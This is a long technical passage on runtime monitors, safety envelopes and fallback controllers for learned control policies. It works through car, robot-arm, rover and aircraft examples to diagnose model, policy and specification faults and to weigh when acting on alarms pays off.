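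A monitor also cannot detect harm that nobody measures. The car's monitor reads distance and speed, and both can match the prediction while an emergency stop injures a passenger. In the robot test, only leaving the workspace counted as unsafe, so an arm that smashed the wine bottle inside the workspace would have counted as safe.

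## Classifying a mismatch as underspecified or non-optimal

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a car crashes without one, engineers have to decide what to fix. Retraining the policy won't help if the environment model overestimates how well the brakes work, and a more accurate model won't help if the policy brakes too late on every road.

### Three sets of states

To find the cause, engineers compare three sets: the predicted envelope, the true safe set and the observed behaviour. Each observed state belongs in one cell of this table:

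| | Inside the true safe set | Outside the true safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the predicted envelope | No alarm, and none needed | No alarm, although a violation is coming (unsound envelope) |
| Outside the predicted envelope | False alarm (conservative envelope) | Correct alarm |

Engineers know the envelope and the observations, so they can tell which row a state is in. They usually can't tell which column.

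Suppose the envelope again assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, so that it requires 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. That distance is exactly right on a wet road. On a dry road, braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs only 25 metres. On a slick road, braking slows it by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres.

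### Two working definitions

A system's *description* consists of its specification, its environment model and its training objective. The description is adequate for a run if the specification forbids every harm that matters, the environment model allows everything that happened, and the objective rewards what the designers wanted.

A mismatch here can be a disagreement among the three sets, or between what the system did and what its designers wanted. It is *underspecified* if the description leaves out something that decided the outcome. It is *non-optimal* if the description is adequate but the policy, or the envelope computed from the description, falls short of what was attainable.

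These are working definitions. This distinction seems to have no established terms, and "underspecified" already has a different technical meaning in machine learning.

### Five cases with one car

In each of these cases, the specification is "the car never touches the truck", and a controller monitor reports envelope violations without intervening. In all but the last case, the car approaches at 20 metres per second.

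| Case | What the car does | Alarm | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slick road | Brakes at 45 m | No | Hits the truck at 6.3 m/s | Underspecified model |
| Dry road | Brakes at 30 m | Yes | Stops 5 m short | Non-optimal envelope |
| Wet road | Holds speed to 35 m, then accelerates | Yes | Hits the truck at 23 m/s | Non-optimal policy |
| Wet road with a cyclist | Brakes at 45 m | No | Stops short of the truck but hits the cyclist | Underspecified requirement |
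| Parked car | Never moves | No | Nothing happens | Either, depending on the objective |

On the slick road, the policy did what the envelope allowed. The envelope was unsound because the model left out friction, and braking on that road was weaker than the minimum braking in the model.

The model's minimum of 5 holds on the dry road, where the actual value is 8. The description is adequate, but the envelope computed from it excludes states from which the car can easily stop. The alarm at 42 metres, where the envelope no longer allows the car to hold its speed, is therefore false.

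On the wet road, the model is exactly right, and braking at any distance above 40 metres would have prevented the crash. By 35 metres the crash was unavoidable, but braking could still have reduced the impact speed to about 7 metres per second. The policy made one mistake by holding its speed for too long and another by accelerating.

A cyclist is crossing the road 15 metres in front of the truck, and the car reaches that point at 10 metres per second without breaking any written rule. A state that consists only of speed and distance to the truck cannot represent the cyclist, so nobody could have defined the relevant safe set without first adding a variable.

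The parked car stays inside both the envelope and the true safe set. Whether its policy is at fault depends on the training objective. Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for every 0.1-second control period without a collision. In one minute, a parked car earns 600, and so does a car that drives up to the truck and stops safely. The objective leaves out progress, so the mismatch is underspecified. If the objective also adds 1 for every metre of progress, driving 50 metres in that minute earns 650, so parking is a non-optimal policy.

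### Why an alarm doesn't identify the cause

The monitor receives identical readings on the dry and the wet road down to 35 metres, because the car hasn't braked yet. In both cases the speed is 20 metres per second, the distance shrinks at the same rate, and the policy keeps choosing to hold speed. The alarm comes at the same moment on both roads. The car can still stop on the dry road, but on the wet road it soon won't be able to.

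The absence of an alarm is just as ambiguous. At 45 metres, a car on the slick road is already certain to crash and a car on the wet road is not, but both are inside the envelope. The monitor compares the observations with the envelope, so it lacks the information about the true safe set needed to distinguish the two cases.

If the car stops in time, its earlier states were recoverable under the conditions of that run. A crash doesn't prove that they were unrecoverable, because a better policy might have stopped the car.

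If a shield or fallback controller brakes at 42 metres, engineers can't find out what the policy would have done at 30. But the intervention also tests the brakes. The car stops 17 metres from the truck on the dry road and 2 metres from it on the wet road, so engineers can tell the two roads apart.

### An order for the diagnosis

Engineers can ask whether the sensors were right, whether the model was right, whether the car could still have avoided the harm, and whether the specification names that harm. The order matters because each answer relies on the ones before it.

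The sensors come first because the other three questions rely on the recorded trace. Suppose the distance sensor reads 2 metres too long on the wet road. The policy brakes at a reading of 41 metres, when the true distance is 39, and the car hits the truck at about 3 metres per second. From the trace alone, this looks like an unsound envelope. Comparing the readings with each other can expose some errors, since at 20 metres per second the distance should fall by 2 metres in every control period. But a constant error passes this check, and a fall of 2.1 metres could also mean that the truck is reversing at 1 metre per second. An independent measurement, such as a second sensor or a tape measure at the scene, shows whether the sensor was wrong. If the sensor is simply broken, neither label applies, and the remedy is to repair it.

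To test the model, engineers compare its predictions with the recorded response to each action, using statistical tests to separate real errors from noise. The trace is evidence only about actions the car took. If the car never braked, someone has to run a brake test on the same surface before the weather changes. A result of 4 metres per second squared shows that the envelope is unsound, and a result of 8 shows that it is conservative.

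As another source of evidence, *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) proposes comparing a controller's safety margins in operation with those recorded in simulation. If a car always kept a margin of 6 metres in the simulator but often has only 2 on the road, the operating conditions may differ from the training conditions. This comparison can reveal a problem before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't identify which condition has changed.

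Engineers can also replay a failed run, replacing the policy with an action that is safe according to the model. If the replay still ends in a crash, that suggests a fault in the model or the simulator, as with the 221 crashes under full braking in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*.

Engineers next check whether the car could still have avoided the harm by recalculating the stopping margin for each row of the trace, using the braking they measured. If the margin was positive at first and the policy let it become negative, the policy is at fault. If the margin stayed positive throughout and the monitor still raised an alarm, the envelope was conservative. If engineers had skipped the brake test on the dry road, they would have calculated a margin of −10 metres at a distance of 30 metres and blamed a policy that had done nothing dangerous.

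For more complex systems, no simple formula gives the margin. A run that ends well shows that its states were recoverable in those conditions, but proving that a state was unrecoverable requires showing that every strategy fails, as in CESAR's optimality test. Simulation can provide an estimate, as Sharifi (2024) does with MLCSHE.

Sometimes a run is already unrecoverable when the policy takes over, so the cause lies in whatever put the system in that state. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, encountered what looked like this problem with an autonomous army vehicle whose neural controller had to reach a series of waypoints, each with a required heading and a speed limit. They had trained an early version of the controller only on waypoints that their formal model classed as feasible, but on the real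 vehicle the route planner also requested waypoints outside that class. Further analysis showed that the planner was only partly responsible, because the definition of "feasible" was too conservative and excluded too many of the planner's waypoints.

The last question is whether the specification covers the harm. If the sensors and model were right and the run obeyed every written rule, engineers can write down the rule they think is missing and check the trace against it. The rule "The car never touches any road user" flags the run with the cyclist, which the original rule missed. This confirms that the new rule would have covered the harm, but people still have to judge whether it ought to be a rule.

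The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) draws a related distinction between failures of verified software caused by wrong assumptions about the environment, as on the slick road, and those caused by faulty or incomplete requirements, as with the cyclist. It adds that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that current formal proof methods can't establish that a specification considers everything relevant.

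A person has to do most of this diagnosis. Shoukry's research project poster, *CAREER*, lists "blame analysis" as an objective for AI-controlled systems that fail despite formal verification.

### When several causes overlap

Suppose the car is on the slick road, where it needs 50 metres to stop, and the policy brakes at 38 metres. The envelope is unsound, and the policy has also violated it:

| Correction | Car brakes at | Result |
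|---|---|---|
| None | 38 m | Hits the truck at 9.8 m/s |
| Policy obeys the old envelope | 42 m | Hits the truck at 8 m/s |
| Model corrected, policy unchanged | 38 m | Hits the truck at 9.8 m/s |
| Model corrected, policy obeys the new envelope | 52 m | Stops 2 m short |

Neither correction prevents the crash on its own, so engineers who test them one at a time might wrongly rule out both causes.

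In other cases, correcting either the model or the policy would be enough. Suppose the car's shield uses the old model and so allows the policy to hold its speed until 45 metres on the slick road. A shield with the right braking figure would have stepped in at about 52 metres, and a more cautious policy that braked at 55 metres would not have needed the shield. Under the working definitions, this mismatch is underspecified, because "non-optimal" applies only if the description is adequate. Once engineers have corrected the model, they can check whether the policy still falls short.

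The false alarm on the dry road shows that "attainable" also needs a definition. A larger envelope is safe on that road, but the car can use it only if it can tell that the road is dry. If it cannot, and it must also be safe on wet roads, no envelope can do better than 40 metres, and the false alarm is a consequence of the car's equipment. If the car can measure friction, the envelope is non-optimal. Improving it means adding friction to the model, which is also the remedy for an underspecified model. Engineers therefore have to state which sensors they assume the car has before they call an envelope non-optimal.

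### An optimistic critic or a conservative envelope

Many reinforcement-learning systems train two networks together. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts how well they will turn out. The critic gives another estimate of which states are safe, which engineers can compare with the envelope. Mitsch presents this comparison as an open challenge. When the critic rates a state as safe but the envelope excludes it, the critic may be overestimating the state's safety or the envelope may be too conservative.

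For example, the critic might predict that a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the truck, will stop in time, while the envelope requires 40 metres. The critic is right if the road is dry, which makes the envelope conservative, but on a wet road the 40-metre requirement is correct and the critic's prediction is dangerously optimistic.

Conversely, the critic may predict a crash from 45 metres when the envelope counts that distance as safe. The envelope may then be unsound, as it would be on the slick road. However, a critic normally predicts how the current actor will perform, whereas the envelope depends on whether any sequence of actions would avoid a crash. The critic may therefore predict failure in a recoverable state because the actor is poor.

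Mitsch's question builds on an informal comparison by Kopylov and colleagues. They drew three maps of the positions from which their vehicle could reach a waypoint. The first marked the region they had proved safe, the second a larger region they suspected was safe, and the third the critic's predictions. The colour of each point showed the share of headings from which the vehicle would succeed.

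They found their learned controllers tended to be more aggressive than the formal model allowed, and suspected the envelope was too conservative. With a minimum turning radius of 5 metres, the proved region excluded a circle of radius 10 metres. They thought excluding a slightly shifted circle of about 9.7 metres might be enough, but had not been able to prove it.

The critic's map supports that suspicion but does not confirm it, because the critic learned in a simulator whose vehicle differed from the one in the formal model. Kopylov and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing the maps for 0.5 metres per second, a speed at which the two vehicles behave more alike. At higher speeds, a disagreement could also come from the difference between the models.

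Their earlier correction had stronger evidence. They found that the original definition of a feasible waypoint was too conservative, relaxed it, and proved the new version safe in KeYmaera X. If the model is right, a proof of a larger envelope shows that the added states are safe and that the original envelope was too conservative in excluding them.

The project also had an underspecified model. In the first simulator, the controller reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately, so the team retrained the controller in a more realistic simulator. The formal model still assumed that steering could change instantly, so its safety net worked in the first simulator but couldn't be used on the real vehicle. Neither a better critic nor a larger envelope computed from the same model would have solved this.

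The same ambiguity arises when the envelope is itself a neural network. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors a neural policy together with a learned certificate, a function meant to show that the policy is safe. A violation can come from a bad policy or from a bad certificate for a good policy, and the method can repair both the policy and the certificate.

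### Specification and performance in ISO 21448

The car industry separates hazards caused by faults from hazards in systems that have no fault in the usual sense. This distinction overlaps with the working labels but doesn't match them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers hazards without a fault, such as a driving function that works as built but can't perceive its surroundings correctly. The ISO 26262 series covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including a broken sensor.

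ISO 21448 calls the cause of such a hazard a *functional insufficiency* and divides it into two types. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One example is an incomplete following-distance rule in adaptive cruise control that leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a computer's speed.

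Either type causes harm only when a *triggering condition* activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an automatic braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes. The system's inaccurate perception is the performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the error are the triggering condition. Separating the two helps with diagnosis because a triggering condition, such as a slick road, isn't a defect in the car.

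The five cases would probably fall into these categories:

| Case | Working label | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Slick road | Underspecified model | Insufficiency of specification |
| False alarm on a dry road | Non-optimal envelope | None, unless the response to the alarm is hazardous |
| Late braking on a wet road | Non-optimal policy | Performance insufficiency |
| Cyclist | Underspecified requirement | Insufficiency of specification |
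| Parked car | Either | None, unless standing still is hazardous |

The ISO terms apply only to insufficiencies that contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. A car that is merely too cautious can therefore be non-optimal without having a functional insufficiency.

A performance insufficiency in the ISO sense can also produce a mismatch that is underspecified under the working definition. Suppose the car's camera can recognise a truck only from 35 metres, but the envelope is based on the assumption that it can do so from any distance. At 20 metres per second on a wet road, the camera recognises the truck too late. Its limited range is the performance insufficiency, and the mismatch is underspecified because the description left out that range.

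The standard also defines a *multiple-point functional insufficiency* as one that leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with insufficiencies in other elements. The crash in which the policy braked late and the shield used the wrong braking figure fits this definition, since correcting either fault would have prevented it.

### Underspecification in machine learning

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term "underspecified" to a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained network. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many networks that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. These networks may still behave very differently in use. Which one the engineers get can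 depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights.

Suppose engineers train ten truck detectors that differ only in their random seeds, and each recognises 99 per cent of the trucks in held-out images. They then test the detectors on images taken in heavy rain. If the scores range from 70 to 98 per cent, the pipeline is underspecified, because the original test could not distinguish the detectors that work in rain from those that don't. If all ten score about 75 per cent, the more likely cause is what D'Amour and colleagues call a *structural* failure, where the best solution for the training data is a poor one for the real task.

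One example of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, so using the ink improved the network's accuracy on the training data. The marks would not be there when the network had to make its own diagnosis. Retraining with a different seed wouldn't help, because any network that did as well as possible on that data would use the ink.

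The test on rainy images is a *stress test*, which checks a behaviour that the ordinary held-out test doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: comparing results across subgroups of the data, testing on data that differs from the training data in a particular way, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They ran stress tests on networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all four areas. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, similarly warn that held-out tests don't generally give a realistic estimate of a network's accuracy in deployment.

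This meaning differs from the working label in two ways. First, D'Amour and colleagues describe a pipeline, which can be underspecified even if the network it returns never fails, while the working label describes a particular mismatch and what the description left out. Second, the working label would also cover the ink example, because the training data left out the conditions of use, but D'Amour and colleagues explicitly contrast that kind of failure with underspecification.

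Their method can still help with the parked car. Engineers can train several policies with different seeds and compare their behaviour and rewards. If some policies park and others drive, and all earn the same reward, the objective doesn't determine whether the car should move. If the parked policies earn less, they are non-optimal. If every policy parks, the objective may favour parking, or the training method may consistently fail to find anything better. Engineers can then score a simple hand-written driving policy on the same objective. If it earns more than the parked policies, the training method failed to find a better policy.

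## Fallback and handover after an alarm

A shield corrects one action at a time. Engineers can also respond to an alarm by giving control of the whole system to a fallback controller until the danger has passed.

### The Simplex switch

In Sha's Simplex architecture, the learned controller keeps control only while the fallback could recover from every state the system might reach before the next check. The switching point therefore depends on what the fallback can do and how quickly it can take over.

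Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on the wet road, and its fallback brakes fully. The car needs 40 metres to stop, but the monitor has to switch earlier, because the policy keeps control until the next check and the brakes take time to respond. The table shows the distance from the truck at which the monitor has to act:

| Total delay (s) | If the policy holds speed (m) | If it accelerates at 2 m/s² (m) |
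|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 101.6 |

A monitor that can't predict the policy's commands has to use the last column.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. In both, the network runs on one part of a chip, while the monitor and fallback run on another, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side can't disable them.

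In the first system, a network balances a rod on a rotating arm. The fallback is a simple feedback controller that can rebalance the rod from within an estimated region. An index measures how close the rod is to the edge of that region, with 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 or the network's output arrives late. In a recorded test, someone pushed the rod, the network began to lose control, and the fallback restored balance.

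This monitor checks the current state, although the Simplex rule requires it to predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable region between checks. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was conservative. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead a monitor needs to look. Their wheeled robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path and has two fallback controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually gets back to the path sooner. Before operation, the researchers computed each fallback's recoverable region for different path curvatures. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where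 the main controller's command will take the robot and checks whether either fallback could recover from there. During a recovery, it can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

In 4,000 simulated runs with an accurate model, looking one step ahead was enough, even when the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, one step was far too short. These are the combined results for circular paths, again with deliberate faults:

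| Look-ahead (s) | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Furthest from path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The model left out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. A longer look-ahead compensated for this, but the researchers found the length by trial, so the proof doesn't cover it. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the system kept a vehicle controlled by a neural network within 0.42 metres of an urban path in three runs.

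### Stopping, slowing down or calling a human

A car or ground robot doesn't always need to stop after an alarm. The second system by Nesti and colleagues, a rover that drives along a corridor, has three zones based on its distance from obstacles. In the outer two zones, the network keeps driving, but the fallback limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, the fallback stops the rover, and a human has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

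When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to simulate an attack, the speed limits were enough for the rover to finish the course without stopping. They had set the zones by experiment because the floor was slippery. They made the side zones smaller than the front ones because larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide.

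Asking a human to take over immediately is harder. If a driver needs two seconds to look up and brake, the car has to raise the alarm about 100 metres from the truck. The rover avoids this problem by stopping automatically and letting a human decide whether to restart it. Test pilots can respond faster because watching the controller is their job. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies in formation, an automatic system prevents collisions, and a safety pilot can take control at any time. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a drone test system that can carry out its emergency plans automatically or through the pilot.

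### A fallback tested on a fighter jet

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre it can keep flying safely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports testing one on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, during five flights in September 2024. The system, Guardrails, uses a level 180-degree turn as its fallback. It repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates *h*, the smallest safety margin during the turn.

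Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the boundary, where the fallback has full control. When λ is 0.75, a pilot command of 4 g and a fallback command of 1 g combine into a command of 1.75 g.

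The pilots tried to break through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and a virtual fence. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests, kept the aircraft inside these limits, and returned control when the pilot turned away from them. However, the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the fallback more control, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority.

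These flights had human pilots in control, so they show that the fallback works on a full-size aircraft but not how it would interact with a learned policy. Blending can also produce a command that neither controller would have chosen. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command may steer the vehicle straight into it. Guardrails deals with this by giving the fallback full control at the boundary, but the proof again depends on the model.

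### Handing control back

If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the envelope permits, the policy may immediately use up the remaining margin. Suppose the fallback starts braking on the wet road when the car is 42 metres from the truck, 2 metres more than it needs to stop. Once the car has slowed to 14 metres per second, the envelope allows it to accelerate again. If the policy accelerates for a single control period before the fallback resumes braking, the car will stop less than 3 centimetres from the truck.

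Engineers therefore usually set a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. The monitor for the balanced rod switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and switches back only when it falls below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues return control when the robot is well inside a region close to its path. In their simulations, shrinking this region by up to 20 per cent had no consistent effect, so the best threshold depends on the system.

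Being back in a safe state doesn't show that the cause of the alarm is gone. If the policy failed because its camera is dirty, it will probably fail again when it takes back control. If a model monitor raised the alarm, the region used to decide when to switch back may be wrong. In these cases, it makes more sense to require a human check, or new measurements that agree with the model, before the policy resumes.

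### When the fallback's proof no longer applies

The fallback and the envelope usually rely on the same environment model, so an error in that model can affect both. On the slick road, where the vehicle decelerates at only 4 m/s² under full braking, it may still hit the truck even if the fallback brakes as designed.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, propose a different response, called *Justified Speculative Control*. It restricts a learning system to verified actions while the model is accurate and lifts the restriction when the model fails. Each control period has four steps:

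1. The learner observes the current state.
2. A model monitor checks whether the model can explain how the last action led to this state. At the start of a run, the check passes automatically.
3. If the check passes, the learner chooses from the actions that the controller monitor allows. If it fails, the learner chooses from all actions.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its estimates from the result.

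The check covers only the latest step, so the learner's choices are restricted again as soon as one step fits the model. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe throughout learning if the model is accurate, but the proof doesn't cover the steps on which the learner may choose freely.

They tested the method on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it or losing it. In one version, the simulation matched the model. In the other, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by two units on 5 per cent of steps. They trained each learner for 100,000 steps and then tried it from 12,848 starting states:

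| Simulation | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| | Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden jumps | Justified Speculative Control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| | Ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method prevented almost all crashes, but it lost the car in front in runs from 96 per cent of the starting states. According to the paper's text, there were fewer of these losses than with ordinary learning, but according to its figures there were over five times as many.

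In a further test, the learner received a reward for returning to states that the model could explain. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 when jumps occurred on half the steps, but only from 3 to 2 when they occurred on 5 per cent.

A model failure removes the proof that the verified actions are safe, but it doesn't show that any other action is better. It therefore doesn't support the premise, reflected in the method's name, that a failed model justifies unverified actions. Suppose the model monitor detects the slick road when the car is 42 metres from the truck and moving at 20 metres per second. Full braking, the verified action, is still the best of three options because the car hits the truck at 8 metres per second, compared with 20 if it holds speed and almost 24 if it accelerates.

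Sometimes an unverified action is better. If the truck starts reversing towards a stopped car, a model in which the truck is stationary would keep the car where it is, while backing away would prevent the collision. But the learner needs some reason to prefer backing away, and while it is still exploring it may pick an action at random.

The experiments compare the method with a learner that was never restricted, so they don't show whether the extra freedom helped. Testing that would require a comparison with a learner that keeps to the verified actions after a model alarm. Most of the benefit may have come from the restriction, which still applied on most steps when jumps were rare. Until someone runs that comparison, a more cautious approach is to keep the fallback in control and assume the worst model that still fits the observations, as *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*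 does with its list of candidate models.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even an accurate monitor can make things worse if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 would fail, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of good runs. In 100,000 runs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so under 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures detected and *f* the false-alarm rate. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile if

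*p* × *d* × (gain from a correct intervention) > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false one).

In this example, the benefit of a correct intervention has to be more than 10.5 times the harm of a false one. If only half the correct alarms come early enough to help, it has to be more than 21 times the harm. Preventing a fatal car crash easily outweighs 21 instances of unnecessary braking, but preventing a robot from taking too long to pick up a bowl may not outweigh that many false interventions.

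Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system intervene later. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the F-16's ground-collision system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. This works only if the fallback can still recover when it takes over.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on alarms helps two networks that control simulated robot arms, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. They saved the state of the simulator and network every 8 or 10 steps during 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. They then ran 128,340 simulated continuations from these saved states to compare letting the network continue with interrupting it for a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release its grip, and pulls back before the network resumes. They used the original runs to calculate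 the effect of a third response, stopping and starting again.

The response to an alarm strongly affected whether a run could be recovered. In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a saved state from which continuing was likely to succeed at least half the time. The scripted recovery raised this number to 33, but the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures when the networks were deliberately weakened.

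Stopping and restarting rarely paid off. For one monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress, the figures for OpenVLA-OFT were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% |
| Failures detected | 87.9% |
| Time saved by stopping a failing run early | 0.09 resets |
| Cost of stopping a good run | 1.24 resets |
| Highest worthwhile false-alarm rate | 1.0% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% |

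The researchers measured penalties in robot resets and assumed that a typical successful run carries a penalty of a tenth of a reset. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be only about 2 to 3.3 per cent.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of the 15 had a clearly lower total cost than never intervening. With alarm thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight setups raised no alarms on the test runs. Triggering the scripted recovery after an alarm, instead of a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of at least three. For the two full-strength networks, however, it still wasn't shown to be better than never intervening.

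Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues don't conclude that monitors are useless. In separate calculations for the weakened networks, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six evaluations, with the largest saving where 34 per cent of runs failed. All 262 failures were timeouts in a simulator, so stopping early could save only time. By the same formula, the monitor in the table would break even if each failure also caused damage worth about 0.6 resets and the alarms came early enough to prevent it. In the barrier study described earlier, where a failure meant leaving a safe workspace, stopping at the alarm prevented most of the unsafe runs.

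### A learned correction or a simple retreat

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, compared responses to the same kind of alarm. They ran π0.5 on four simulated tasks with a monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stalled. In one response, a small neural network trained on successful rescues controlled the arm for 40 steps before handing it back to π0.5. The simpler response spent 40 steps moving the arm back towards where it had been 120 steps earlier. Another version replaced the monitor with a timer that triggered the retreat at a fixed step.

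Because π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random, a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without correction. The researchers therefore ran each starting scene with and without correction, and also repeated it without correction as a placebo. On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, 63.5 per cent of failed runs succeeded with the learned corrector, compared with 43.2 per cent when repeated without it.

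The corrector also spoiled 29.1 per cent of the runs that had succeeded without it. The success rate without correction was 54 per cent, so the overall change was 0.46 × 63.5 − 0.54 × 29.1, or about 13.5 percentage points. The next table compares this with the other responses on the hammer task:

| Response | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned corrector | +13.5 | 972 |
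| Retreat when the monitor raises an alarm | +14.9 | 972 |
| Retreat at a fixed time | +15.3 | 972 |
| Pause, or repeat one fixed action | Less than 2 either way | 324 |
| Planner with full access to the simulator | About −15 | 324 |

A second round of tests also detected no difference between the corrector and the timed retreat. Sheng and colleagues don't call the two equivalent, because the uncertainty was too large to rule out a five-point difference in every comparison. The planner's result is only a rough indication, since they hadn't saved the paired results.

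Letting the learned corrector control the arm for 80 steps instead of 40 lowered the success rate by about four points, averaged over three tasks.

On the other three tasks, neither the corrector nor the retreat produced a detectable gain. On one of them, the retreat spoiled a larger share of otherwise successful runs than the placebo did, by 12.6 percentage points, but the evidence for this was weak. The comparison covers one network in one simulator, and its main finding depends on a single task. A simulated arm can usually move back without hitting anything, but a car can safely reverse away from a truck only if the road behind it is clear.

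## Correcting the envelope, the specification or the network

Once engineers know why a mismatch occurred, they can repair the part that caused it. The system has to stay safe in the meantime, and often has to keep working too.

| Cause | Lasting repair | Safety during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains an uncertain quantity | Bound the quantity with data, under a proof that covers every value | Assume the worst value that the data still allow |
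| The model has the wrong equations | Change the equations, control conditions and proof together | Take only actions that are safe under every remaining model |
| An assumption in the specification fails | Weaken the assumption, and any guarantee that has become impossible | Pause, or let a fallback take over |
| The policy chooses badly | Retrain it on the actions that the monitor rejected | Let the fallback drive |

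### One proof for many roads

An envelope based on the worst plausible braking rate is conservative on most days. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves such values as unknowns in the proof. For the car, the proof would establish that, for any positive *b*, the shield is safe whenever the true braking rate is at least *b*. An inference module infers *b* from measurements while the car drives, and nobody has to repeat the proof when *b* changes.

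Suppose the engineers know only that full braking removes at least 4 metres per second each second, so the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The car then brakes fully a few times on an empty stretch. The readings average 5, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. To keep the chance of overestimating the brakes below one in a million, the module subtracts 4.75 × 0.5/√*n* from the average of *n* readings:

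| Readings | Margin subtracted | Braking the shield can rely on | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 4 (the old bound) | 50 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 4.52 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 4.76 | 42.0 |

Each estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the engineers accept. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing and the guarantee still holds. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget, because a poor decision makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe.

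The engineers must also prove that tightening a bound never makes a permitted state forbidden. Otherwise a new measurement could put the car outside its own envelope. Bounds on fixed quantities can therefore only tighten, and the envelope can only widen, so the shield will keep using 4.76 even if the road turns to ice.

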